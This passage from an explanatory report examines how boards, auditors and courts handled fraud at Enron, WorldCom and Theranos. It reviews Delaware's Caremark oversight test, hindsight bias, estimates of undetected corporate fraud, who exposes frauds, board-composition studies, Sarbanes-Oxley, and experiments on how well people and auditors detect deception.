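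Enron's outside directors also settled the main claims against them in October 2004. The University of California led the investors' case, and UCSF's *UC Reaches $168-Million Settlement with Enron Directors in Securities Fraud Case* (2005) reported that insurers would provide $155 million and the directors more than $13 million. Eighteen former directors settled, but only ten paid personally, according to Perkins Coie's *Happy New Year Recent Securities Litigation Settlements*. The law firm believed that the ten gave up about 10 per cent of what they had received from trading Enron shares. If so, they kept roughly $117 million before tax. CBS News reported that directors had paid former employees $1.5 million in an earlier settlement.

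Bebchuk (2005) argued in *What's $13 Million Among Friends?* that Enron's directors had still not been held accountable "in any meaningful way". The 10 per cent figure supports him, but he assumes that the directors were at fault, which no trial established. *Outside Director Liability* notes that there was no evidence in either case that the outside directors knowingly took part in fraud.

The amounts the directors personally paid are poor evidence of what they should have noticed. Perkins Coie pointed out that public bodies led both cases and may have insisted on personal payments for that reason. WorldCom's directors also paid a much larger percentage of their wealth than Enron's directors paid of what they made from selling stock, even though Andersen had warned Enron's directors more explicitly.

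### Delaware's test for failure to monitor

Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, has a separate test for directors who fail to monitor their company. Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any money they win goes to the company. The test comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. The judge approved a settlement and explained what shareholders would have had to prove.

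Shareholders can now make two arguments, which the National Law Review calls the "information systems" and "red flag" theories. The first is that the directors set up no system for reporting problems to them. The second is that they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, or ignored the problems it revealed. Delaware courts require bad faith, so a director who sincerely believes that he is doing enough will usually win, even if he is wrong. Wilson's summary of *Caremark* as covering directors who "knew or should have known" of violations therefore makes the test sound easier to meet than it is.

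*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders could sometimes meet this test. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and a listeria outbreak linked to its factories killed three people. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety, and the minutes recorded no discussion of the subject even during the outbreak. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim proceed.

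The trial took place in early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described the directors as very likely to win, although their testimony had raised doubts about how the company reported problems. The court does not seem to have ruled by early October 2026. The CLS Blue Sky Blog noted that a trial of Meta's directors had opened in July 2025, but the parties settled on its second day.

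Other claims have recently survived a first challenge. In September 2025 a judge let a claim proceed against the directors of Regions, a bank that had paid $191 million to settle a regulator's case over overdraft fees. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Another Caremark Claim to Proceed* reports that the judge saw "no straight-faced argument" that Regions lacked a reporting system, but found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the directors ignored red flags. In January 2026, according to Hanley's *Chancery Court*, another judge let a claim proceed that directors of eXp World Holdings had failed to respond to allegations of sexual misconduct.

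On 13 August 2026, Boeing's directors won a shareholder lawsuit over a door plug that blew out of one of the company's planes in January 2024 because workers had removed its bolts and not put them back. The shareholders pointed to dozens of alleged red flags in reports to the board about suppliers, inexperienced workers and poor quality control. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* says the complaint devoted 95 pages to routine reports and presentations. Justice Morgan Zurn took these as evidence that the board had a working oversight system and had used its judgement about the risks. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, a red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company and relate closely to the harm that followed, and the directors must have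 consciously ignored it.

Shareholders have to make specific allegations of this kind before they can question the directors under oath. They usually base them on board papers that the company has to let them inspect. An active board's papers tend to show directors discussing the problem, while a passive board's may show that no warning reached it. Most claims that survive involve a board that had no system at all for monitoring its main risk, or one that received an explicit warning and did little about it.

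A board can oversee a company badly and still win a *Caremark* case. WorldCom's board would probably have passed this test, because it had a reporting system, at least on paper, and its directors apparently did not know of the fraud. Delaware's rules did not directly govern WorldCom or Enron, however, since WorldCom was a Georgia company and Enron an Oregon one.

Theranos looks more like Blue Bell, since it also had one main business and no system for the board to monitor it. According to Wilson, Theranos went months without a laboratory director and then appointed a dermatologist who was not qualified for the job. It also cheated on the proficiency tests that regulators require by running the samples on commercial machines instead of its own. Wilson adds that Holmes fired the chief financial officer in 2006 after he objected to a faked demonstration, and that no director seemed to ask why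 he had left.

No court seems to have applied the *Caremark* standard to Theranos's board. Investors sued the company and its executives for deceiving them, which was a more direct way to recover their money. Any damages from a *Caremark* claim would have gone to the company, which Holmes controlled until 2018, a few months before it closed.

### How far to discount for hindsight

Everyone who judged these boards knew that the companies had failed. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how much knowing the outcome can affect judgment. They asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and told them that it should if the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. A second group received the same information, but also learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. In the first group, 24 per cent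 wanted the precaution, while 57 per cent of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, 33 of every 57 people who blamed the city did so because they knew about the flood:

(57 − 24) / 57 ≈ 58 per cent

Professional training doesn't seem to remove hindsight bias. *The Mitigation of Hindsight Bias in Judges' Evaluation of Auditor Decisions* (Anderson, Jennings and colleagues, 1997) found that practising judges assessed an auditor's decision more harshly when they knew it had turned out badly.

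Delaware's courts guard against hindsight by making liability depend on bad faith. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases* quotes Zurn's statement in the Boeing case that directors are not liable "merely because a generalized risk materialized". This standard protects many careless directors as well as honest ones. Cote's rule for underwriters guards against hindsight differently, by basing liability on whether they investigated reasonably rather than on whether they would have succeeded.

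The 58 per cent figure comes from a hypothetical flood, so it may not carry over directly to investigators who spent months with a company's documents. Still, it is some reason to give perhaps half weight to an unsupported claim that a careful director would have noticed something. Two such claims are the special committee's idea that directors might have questioned the trend in WorldCom's capital spending, and the suggestion that the steady line cost ratio should have looked suspicious.

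Other findings need little or no discount for hindsight. WorldCom's directors were careless to lend Ebbers $50 million without setting an interest rate, whether or not the company later collapsed. Nearly three years before Enron's bankruptcy, Duncan wrote that its accounting practices "push limits", and the banks lowered WorldCom's credit rating more than a year before the fraud came out. Hindsight should also have made the special committee more likely to see warnings, so its conclusion that WorldCom's directors had missed no plain one is more credible.

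## Statistical studies of fraud, boards and auditors

People know about Enron, WorldCom and Theranos because their frauds came out. Statistics can help to show whether their boards and auditors were unusual, but researchers can count only the frauds that somebody detected. Suppose that 3 per cent of companies turn out to have been committing fraud in a given year. Perhaps only 3 per cent were cheating and all of them got caught, or perhaps 30 per cent were cheating and nine in ten got away with it. In symbols,

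observed rate = *f* × *d*

where *f* is the share of companies committing fraud and *d* is the chance that a fraud comes to light. To learn *f*, a researcher needs a separate estimate of *d*.

### What Andersen's collapse revealed

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the end of Arthur Andersen to estimate *d*. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001, and all of them soon needed a new auditor. The new auditors had strong reason to examine the accounts they inherited. So did journalists, the companies' own directors, and short sellers, who are investors betting that a share price will fall. Andersen's former clients therefore faced unusual scrutiny because of Enron's collapse, regardless of their own conduct.

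The three economists compared 353 of these former clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen Andersen's collapse, so fear of the extra scrutiny could not have influenced the decision to cheat.

Suppose that fraud was equally common in both groups, and that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients. The rate of exposed fraud would then be *f* among the former clients and *f* × *d* among the other companies. Dividing the second rate by the first gives *d*. The authors did this for four kinds of misconduct. (The numbers of cases below follow from the totals and ratios they published.)

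| Kind of misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed through the auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restated accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Shareholder class actions for securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

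The paper treats the first two rows as the most reliable, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts. Class actions also cover things an auditor might never see, such as the auction house Sotheby's failure to tell shareholders that its revenue depended on price-fixing. Combining the first two rows gave a detection rate of 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about two in three frauds go undetected.

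Between 1998 and early 2005, an average of 3.39 per cent of large companies were committing a fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing by the detection rate gives the total:

3.39 / 0.332 ≈ 10 per cent

This is an estimate of the base rate of fraud among large companies, which anyone weighing an accusation needs to know. The same calculation for restatements gives 41 per cent, but many of those companies had probably misreported something minor. Even the 10 per cent figure is for alleged fraud, because companies nearly always settle these cases before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive.

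### Is the estimate right?

Dyck and colleagues found little evidence that Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies. Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of eight indicators of misconduct for 1998 to 2000. When the researchers repeated their comparison for frauds that came out between 2004 and 2006, after the special scrutiny had presumably faded, they found no significant difference between the groups. Leaving out companies in Texas, where Andersen audited Enron, also made little difference.

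The results are more sensitive to which industries are included. The authors say that their estimates barely moved when they left out one industry at a time. That is true for restatements, but the estimate for auditor-exposed fraud rose from 0.29 to 0.59 when they left out communications and transport, which includes WorldCom's business. The first row of the table has only seven former Andersen clients, and the published ratios imply that four of them came from that industry. The case for a detection rate near one-third therefore rests mainly on restatements.

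The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients is surely false, as the paper acknowledges. If some frauds stayed hidden, the true detection rate is lower than 0.33 and more than 10 per cent of firms commit fraud. The paper therefore presents 10 per cent as a minimum.

A nervous new auditor might have insisted on restating debatable accounts that another firm would have let stand, which would make hidden misconduct look more common than it was. The 10 per cent figure also combines class actions with a detection rate taken from other kinds of misconduct. Using the detection rate for class actions, 0.47, gives about 7 per cent.

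Other methods mostly give higher numbers. A survey of 169 chief financial officers implied that 18 per cent of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent their performance. One statistical model estimated that 15 per cent of companies commit accounting misconduct of the kind the SEC investigates. Another implied that 73 per cent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6 per cent of the manipulation is detected. These figures differ so much partly because each study counts different behaviour, but none is good evidence that overseers catch most of that behaviour.

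### Who brings frauds to light

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, the same three economists (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) had already studied how large frauds are exposed. They collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and read about 800 news articles on each to find out who had first exposed it. For Enron they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, although the press usually called Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, the whistleblower. Share prices fell by an average of about 20 per cent in the two days around the exposure dates they identified, which suggests that the dates were usually right.

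They excluded the cases that came out through the company's own management or board, because they could not tell how many other frauds those people had quietly stopped. This left 152 cases.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Media | 13% |
| Outside auditors | 10.5% |
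| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Short sellers have good reason to hide their part in exposing a scandal, so it was inferred from unusually heavy short selling in the preceding months. This makes the figure for short sellers less reliable than the others.

Outside auditors see a company's books every year, yet they exposed only 16 of the 152 frauds (10.5 per cent) studied by Dyck and colleagues. The study found that people with access to inside information were more likely to expose a fraud, but auditors have that access too. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14 or 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. Nor did they win significantly more business elsewhere. This is some evidence against the theory that reputation keeps auditors honest, but it rests on only 16 cases,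 and some of those auditors may have resigned rather than been fired.

Employees also suffered for speaking up. In 82 per cent of the cases in which the employee's name was public, he or she was allegedly fired, pushed out or given different duties. Money seems to have encouraged employees to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers, and the successful claimants in this sample received an average of $46.7 million. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14 per cent in other industries. WorldCom's staff could expect no comparable reward for reporting that investors had been deceived. Theranos's staff might have had one, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the SEC pay people whose tips about securities fraud lead to penalties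 of more than $1 million 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected.

More recent figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which surveys its members every two years about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit uncovered 15 per cent, management reviews 13 per cent, and outside audit about 2 per cent.

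The 2 per cent is not directly comparable with the 10.5 per cent in the earlier study. Nine in ten of the ACFE cases involved theft or misuse of the organisation's assets, and the median loss was $104,000. An auditor looking for errors that would matter to investors in a large company could do a good job and never notice a theft of that size. Only 6 per cent of the cases involved false financial statements. The examiners also chose which cases to submit, so nobody knows how representative the cases are.

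ACFE found that frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, while those by owners and executives lasted 23 months and cost more than nine times as much. This pattern fits the three companies in this report. Frauds involving three or more people lasted a median of 12 months, the same as those involving one person, even though more people could have talked. Dozens of WorldCom's accountants knew or suspected something, and their silence was apparently not unusual.

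Boards were often not told about a fraud even after it had been discovered. Somebody alerted the board in 25 per cent of cases and an independent audit committee in 13 per cent. Most of the frauds were small thefts that a board might reasonably leave to managers. Still, a director who has heard of no fraud at his company has little evidence that there is none.

### Do some boards have fewer frauds?

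Mark Beasley's *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between the Board of Director Composition and Financial Statement Fraud* (1996) is the best-known early study of boards and fraud. Beasley matched 75 companies that had published fraudulent accounts with 75 similar companies that had no known fraud. Outside directors held about half of the seats at the fraudulent companies and nearly two-thirds at the others. Whether a company had an audit committee made no significant difference to the likelihood of fraud.

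Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha (2005) got a different result in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*. They compared 159 companies that had restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001 with similar companies that had not. Board and audit committee independence was unrelated to restatements. But restatements were less common where an independent director on the board or audit committee had a background in accounting or finance, and more common where the chief executive belonged to the founding family.

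The two studies can both be right. Beasley's frauds dated from the 1980s and early 1990s, when many boards still included many executives. By 2000 outside directors held most of the seats at most large companies, so boards differed less from one another. A restatement is also not the same as a fraud. In 2010 Beasley and three colleagues examined 347 alleged frauds from 1998 to 2007 for a group of American accounting bodies and found few meaningful differences between the boards of the companies involved and other boards.

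Who chose the directors may matter more than whether they are formally independent. In *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, Vikramaditya Khanna, E. Han Kim and Yao Lu (2015) measured the share of a company's senior executives and directors who were appointed during the chief executive's tenure. Companies with a higher share were more likely to commit fraud and less likely to be caught. Ties from past jobs, universities or clubs had no significant effect. On this evidence, the fact that Theranos's directors had joined under Holmes was a worse sign than the fact that so many of them already knew George Shultz.

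Enron's board had many outside directors and accounting expertise, so it would have looked safe on the measures in the first two studies. This is consistent with Agrawal and Chadha's finding, which describes an average. Even if expertise halved the risk of a restatement, many companies with expert directors would still have to restate their accounts.

All of these studies share the problem of hidden fraud. Imagine that 8 per cent of companies with vigilant boards commit fraud and half of them are caught, while 12 per cent of companies with sleepy boards commit fraud and a quarter are caught. The observed rates are

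0.08 × 0.5 = 4 per cent for the vigilant boards

0.12 × 0.25 = 3 per cent for the sleepy ones

Vigilance uncovers more fraud, so counting only detected frauds would make it look as if vigilance makes things worse. Khanna, Kim and Lu tried to separate committing fraud from getting caught, but they had to use a statistical model because nobody has a list of undetected frauds.

Agrawal and Chadha also found no link between restatements and the consulting work that a company bought from its auditor, which counts against Coffee's view that consulting fees corrupted audits. The same caution applies here, because a corrupted auditor might be less likely to demand a restatement.

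### Checking the accounts against physical measures

Executives who control the ledger can make one set of figures agree with another, as Sullivan did at WorldCom, but they find it harder to invent factories, shops or staff. *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk*, by Joseph Brazel, Keith Jones and Mark Zimbelman (2009), tests whether this difference helps to identify fraud.

For each company they took the growth in reported revenue and subtracted the growth in some physical measure of the business, such as its employees or the size of its premises. Suppose that a retailer reports that revenue rose by 30 per cent, while its floor space grew by 5 per cent. The gap is 25 percentage points. If a competitor's revenue grew by 8 per cent and its floor space by 6 per cent, its gap is only 2 points, and somebody should ask the first retailer how it is selling so much more in each shop.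 (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

The researchers compared companies that had committed fraud with competitors that had no known fraud. The gap was significantly larger at the fraudulent companies. It still helped to distinguish them after the researchers controlled for other known warning signs, so it provided information that the financial figures alone did not.

A large gap can have an innocent cause, such as a price rise, a switch from employees to contractors, or a new product that needs few people to produce. The comparison with a competitor rules out some of these explanations but not all. Outsiders usually get the physical measures from the company itself, but these are still more useful than another ratio from the accounts because an auditor or director can go and count shops.

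A test for fraud has to check the figures that are being misstated. Understated costs accounted for much of the money in WorldCom's fraud, so comparing revenue with staff numbers might have revealed nothing. It would have been better to compare line costs, the cost of carrying calls, with the network capacity WorldCom was leasing, because the leases were growing while reported line costs stayed level with revenue. At Theranos, a director could have compared the forecast of $140 million in revenue for 2014 with the number of patients having their blood drawn in Walgreens stores.

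### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 applies mainly to public companies, so most of it would not have touched Theranos. Several of its provisions respond directly to what had gone wrong at the other two:

- The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts, and face criminal penalties if they knowingly certify false ones.
- Managers must assess the company's internal controls every year. At larger companies the outside auditor must give an opinion on the controls as well.
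- The audit committee, made up entirely of independent directors, hires and oversees the auditor. It must also have a way for employees to send it complaints about accounting anonymously.
- An auditor may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits, and the partner in charge must change every five years.
- Companies may not retaliate against employees who report fraud.

Dyck and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the Act reduced fraud. They found that the share of large companies committing a fraud that later led to a class action fell from 4.8 per cent in 2000–2001 to 2.3 per cent in 2004–2005. But fraud tends to rise in booms, and the stock-market boom had ended before Congress passed the Act. Restatements rose from 12 to 18 per cent, perhaps because auditors had become stricter about old mistakes.

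They did work out how effective it would have to be to pay for itself. Earlier research suggested that a detected fraud costs shareholders 25 per cent of the company's value and an undetected one 10.9 per cent. If a third of frauds are detected, the average is about 15.6 per cent. American shares were worth $16 trillion in 2004, so each percentage point off the fraud rate would have saved

0.01 × 0.156 × $16 trillion ≈ $25 billion a year

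Complying with the Act cost companies about $19.9 billion a year. The Act would therefore have been worth the money if it cut the share of companies committing fraud from 10 per cent to a little over 9. That is a small reduction, but the calculation relies on a rough estimate of the cost of undetected fraud, based on the poor returns on shares of companies whose accounts merely looked manipulated.

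There is better evidence that auditors changed their behaviour. In their earlier study, Dyck and colleagues found that auditors' share of externally exposed frauds rose from 6 per cent to 24 per cent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. They attributed this to an auditing standard of October 2002 that gave auditors more responsibility for looking for fraud. Part of the increase may have been temporary, because new auditors were going through the accounts of Andersen's former clients in those years. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the Act's protection for employees led more of them to come forward. Given what happened to most of the named whistleblowers, employees may have thought that a right to sue over retaliation would not make up for losing their jobs.

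The Act also ended the audit profession's self-regulation by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and can punish audit firms. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision from the final law.

The board's inspectors choose some of a firm's audits each year and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. In 2024 they found at least one important gap in the evidence in 39 per cent of the audits they examined, down from 46 per cent the year before. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. Inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The accounts in a deficient audit may still be accurate, but the auditor signed without having done enough work to know, as Andersen did at WorldCom.

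## Experiments on how well people detect deception

WorldCom's directors trusted Scott Sullivan partly because he could answer any question in detail without notes. Psychologists have spent decades testing how well people can detect lies from the way someone talks. They usually record volunteers telling lies and truths, play the recordings to other people, and ask which statements were false. Unlike someone investigating a company, the psychologists already know which statements were false.

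*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments on detecting deception, with 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. With this many judges, the extra 4 points can't be luck, so people have some ability to detect lies. But even the most successful group averaged only 73 per cent, and small groups sometimes do well by chance.

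### Stakes, expertise and questioning

A volunteer in a laboratory loses little if nobody believes him, while Sullivan risked prison. Perhaps people with more to lose give themselves away. In 20 experiments that varied how much the speakers wanted to be believed, motivated speakers' lies were slightly easier to tell from their truths. Bond and DePaulo found no such advantage when they compared whole studies with one another. They did find that motivated speakers looked less honest in silent video, whether or not they were lying. Judges believed 47 per cent of their statements, against 54 per cent for speakers with no special motive. An honest executive who is afraid of losing his job might therefore look guilty. (No experiment can ethically threaten a volunteer with 25 years in prison, so the effect of stakes that high remains uncertain.)

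Police officers and judges rarely detect deception better than chance or better than novices, according to research reviewed in *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017). The paper also describes simulated audit interviews in which business students played the client. Experienced and inexperienced auditors paid attention to different signs of lying, but neither group did better than chance, and training did not help senior accountants.

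Talking to the speaker doesn't seem to help much either. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between people who took part in the conversation and those who only watched it. Judges who had seen the speaker before were right 56 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for those who hadn't. But they were also more inclined to believe the speaker, which is a drawback for a director who has known the chief executive for years.

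### Why liars are hard to spot

People may detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few signs at all, and there is evidence for both explanations. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. Researchers tested 158 possible signs of lying and found that most had no connection with lying and the rest had only a weak one. Judges who watched silent video were right 50.5 per cent of the time, close to chance, and did worse than judges who read a transcript.

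Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, examined which impressions make people think someone is lying. Seeming incompetent was one of the strongest, with a correlation of 0.59. This is a problem for anyone who oversees a very capable executive. Sullivan and Elizabeth Holmes both came across as highly competent, which would have made their directors less suspicious.

Several overseers watching the same person may not detect deception much better than one. Science News' *Lie defectives* reported a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo concluded that a judgement of deception depends more on the speaker than on the judge. Some people look honest and others do not, regardless of what they are saying. Judges were more likely to believe a liar who looked honest than a truthful person who did not.

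The psychologist Street argues that people judging whether a speaker is lying make informed guesses when the speaker's behaviour offers few clues, and that this is a sensible way to adapt. If most people tell the truth most of the time, someone who believes nearly everyone will usually be right. But this habit works worst with the few people an overseer most needs to catch.

### What an accusation is worth when lies are rare

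In most of these experiments half of the statements are lies. Executives presumably deceive their boards less often than that. Suppose that 10 per cent of their statements are deceptive, the same as the estimated share of large companies committing fraud, and that a director judges both kinds correctly 54 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 statements:

- 100 are deceptive, and the director correctly calls 54 of them lies.
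- 900 are honest, and the director wrongly calls 414 of them lies.

The share of his accusations that are correct is

54 / (54 + 414) ≈ 12 per cent

Nearly nine in ten of the people the listener accuses of lying are telling the truth. His judgement adds little information about the statements he believes, too. Of those 532 statements, 486 are honest, or 91 per cent, only slightly more than the 90 per cent he could have predicted before listening to anyone.

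In general, if *b* is the share of statements that are deceptive and *a* is the judge's accuracy on both kinds, the share of accusations that are correct is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

If a judge is equally accurate on honest and deceptive statements, his accusations are more likely to be true than false only when his accuracy exceeds the share of statements that are honest. When one statement in ten is deceptive, he must be right more than 90 per cent of the time. *Detecting Infrequent Deception* makes the same point about polygraph screening, and concludes that the accuracy required is far higher than even the polygraph's advocates claim.

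A board could try to pool its members' judgements. If the directors' errors were independent, 14 of them would all have to call a statement a lie before it was more likely than not to be one:

(1/9) × (54/46)¹⁴ ≈ 1.05

The odds of a lie are 1/9 before anyone judges, and each accusation multiplies them by 54/46. WorldCom had fifteen directors, but they all watched the same confident man give the same presentation, so their errors would hardly have been independent.

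### Auditors listening to chief executives

Auditors might do better than the volunteers in these experiments, since they know what false accounts look like. Hobson and colleagues tested 31 auditors from several firms. Most were current or retired partners, and they had an average of 24 years' experience. Each auditor judged excerpts from four earnings calls, in which executives discuss quarterly results with analysts by telephone. The excerpts averaged about seven minutes and came from a set of ten companies. Five of these companies had later restated the results under discussion and had also faced a finding of fraud, a regulator's investigation or a class action. The auditors knew that this was true of half the companies.

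The auditors received each company's main financial statements and a transcript. Some also heard the recording, but this made no significant difference. Half were told that cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they say something they know is untrue, can help reveal deception. They were not told how to recognise it.

The first two rows below give the results from 121 judgements. The other rows apply them to 100 companies, ten of which are fraudulent.

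| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent companies judged correctly | 43% | 70% |
| Honest companies judged correctly | 83% | 72% |
| Frauds caught, out of 10 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Honest companies accused, out of 90 | 15.3 | 25.2 |
| Share of accusations that are correct | 22% | 22% |

Without the instruction, these very experienced auditors missed more than half of the frauds. With it they caught many more, but at a realistic base rate they would also accuse almost four more honest companies for each extra fraud they caught, and their accusations would be no more reliable than before. That trade-off is probably worthwhile if an auditor who suspects fraud only asks for more documents, but it may not be if he resigns or goes to the regulator.

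Hobson and colleagues argue that the instruction did not simply make the auditors more suspicious of everyone, because the drop in accuracy on honest companies was small enough to be chance. They also asked the auditors to mark suspicious passages. In the fraudulent companies' calls, instructed auditors marked 32 per cent of the sentences about the subject of the fraud, while uninstructed auditors marked 21 per cent. Both groups marked about 15 or 16 per cent of the remaining sentences, so the instruction seems to have directed the auditors to the relevant sentences.

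Telling auditors to listen for discomfort may work less well with an ordinary client, though. The researchers chose eight of the ten companies because software had detected much more cognitive dissonance in the voices of executives at the fraudulent companies than at the others. The other two companies were exceptions to this pattern, and the researchers say that allowing for the software's scores didn't change their conclusions. But an auditor who is told to listen for discomfort will do better if the liars he hears are unusually uncomfortable. The researchers also couldn't be certain that every chief executive knew about the fraud.

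Hobson and colleagues think auditors with 24 years' experience lean so far towards innocence because the job teaches them to. A false alarm means extra work, an overspent budget and a quarrel with the client, while a missed fraud may never come out. Supervisors also tend to mark down subordinates whose suspicions come to nothing. Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois that new auditors tend to see fraud where there is none and learn over time not to "cry wolf". The instruction seems to help only people with some experience, since audit students caught about half of the frauds whether or not they received it.

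Software that analyses executives' speech has not been much better. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) looked for patterns in the words chief executives and finance chiefs use on earnings calls. According to Hobson and colleagues, methods of this kind were right 56 to 66 per cent of the time, about as often as auditors who were not given the instruction (63 per cent). Steven Hyde and four colleagues later built a machine-learning model that they say is more accurate. Strategic Management Society's *A New Study Uses Machine Learning to Predict CEO Deception* reports that financial analysts, especially high-status ones, tended to favour the chief executives whom the model rated as deceptive. Analysts who had heard the same executive deceive repeatedly were harder to fool. This finding is more encouraging than the laboratory finding about familiar speakers, perhaps because analysts eventually see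 whether an executive's claims come true, but it depends on the model being right about who was lying.

### Auditors reading manipulated accounts

Most of an auditor's evidence is on paper, so experiments using financial accounts are closer to the real work. Jamal, Johnson and Berryman (1995), in *Detecting Framing Effects in Financial Statements*, gave 24 audit partners four cases each and asked them to act as a second partner reviewing a colleague's audit. In every case management had committed fraud and hidden it behind a misleading description of the company, which the researchers called a frame.

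Some partners considered several interpretations of the figures. In all four cases they recognised that management had presented the figures favourably, but they missed the fraud. Other partners, who also recognised this every time, converted the figures into a standard form and added up the doubtful items, as auditing standards require. They found the fraud in every case. Noticing management's favourable gloss is therefore not enough to detect fraud. The Theranos director who got Holmes's reply about an "FDA framework" might well have recognised it as spin without realising that the company had stopped using the Edison.

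Paul Johnson, Stefano Grazioli, Karim Jamal and Glen Berryman offered a fuller explanation in 2001. They also studied 24 partners and four cases, apparently the same ones, so the two papers should probably count as one piece of evidence. Many partners missed the frauds, but a few consistently detected them. Johnson and his colleagues believed that the successful partners were using what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called an intentional strategy, predicting what someone will do from what that person wants and believes.

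For an auditor, the strategy goes roughly like this:

1. Work out what the accounts should look like, given the company's business and industry.
2. Look for figures that differ from this expectation.
3. Ask whether the difference helps management to reach one of its goals, such as a profit target.
4. Ask what management could have done to produce it, and check for that.

*The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification of Fraud Risks* (Simon, 2008) gives the example of a company that lets customers buy much more on credit without setting aside more money for bad debts. This could be an oversight, but if management badly wants to report another rise in earnings, the auditor should suspect that it is selling to customers who may never pay and hiding the likely losses. At WorldCom, an auditor who started from Sullivan's goal of a steady line cost ratio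 could have asked where he might put excess costs, and the asset accounts were an obvious place to look.

Johnson and his colleagues wrote a computer program that followed this strategy, and it detected the frauds. When they gave the program each partner's mistakes, it reproduced 84 of the 96 results (24 partners with four cases each). They had taken the mistakes from those same 96 results, which makes the match less impressive, but it still shows that gaps in accounting knowledge could explain most of the failures. Under this explanation, people learn to reason about deceivers in everyday life but need specialist knowledge to apply that reasoning to a set of accounts. A Theranos director could have guessed what Holmes might want to hide and still not known which laboratory record would reveal it.

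Auditors can't easily get this knowledge from experience because fraud is rare and most of it stays hidden. If a partner signs 100 audits, ten of them for companies committing fraud, and a third of frauds come to light, he will learn about three or four of his mistakes, often years later. He will remember the other six or seven companies as honest and learn the wrong lesson from them.

Teaching the strategy directly may help. Simon asked some relatively junior auditors to connect the warning signs in a case to management's goals before listing the ways management might be committing fraud. They identified more of the risks that matched the actual fraud than other auditors did, without producing a longer list. Auditors who identified more of the right risks also proposed more of the right tests. Nobody carried out the tests, though, so we don't know how many frauds they would have found.

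Deceivers can also reason about auditors' goals. In *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, Luippold (2009) gave auditors accounts containing an error that let the company meet its earnings target. In some versions, management told the auditors that the risks lay in other accounts. When those accounts were clean, the auditors were unlikely to find the important error. When they contained small, easy errors planted as a distraction, the auditors did best of all, probably because finding a few mistakes made them suspicious of the rest. A clever deceiver would therefore send the auditor to something in perfect order, much as Theranos reportedly did with its state inspector.

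### What the laboratory leaves out

In a typical experiment from Bond and DePaulo's collection, the judge heard a stranger speak for 52 seconds and could not read the stranger's e-mails, telephone his colleagues or come back a week later. Bond and DePaulo also left out studies that gave judges training or systematic aids. Their figure of 54 per cent accuracy is a fair estimate of how well a director can detect deception by watching a presentation, but it greatly understates how well he could detect it by investigating.

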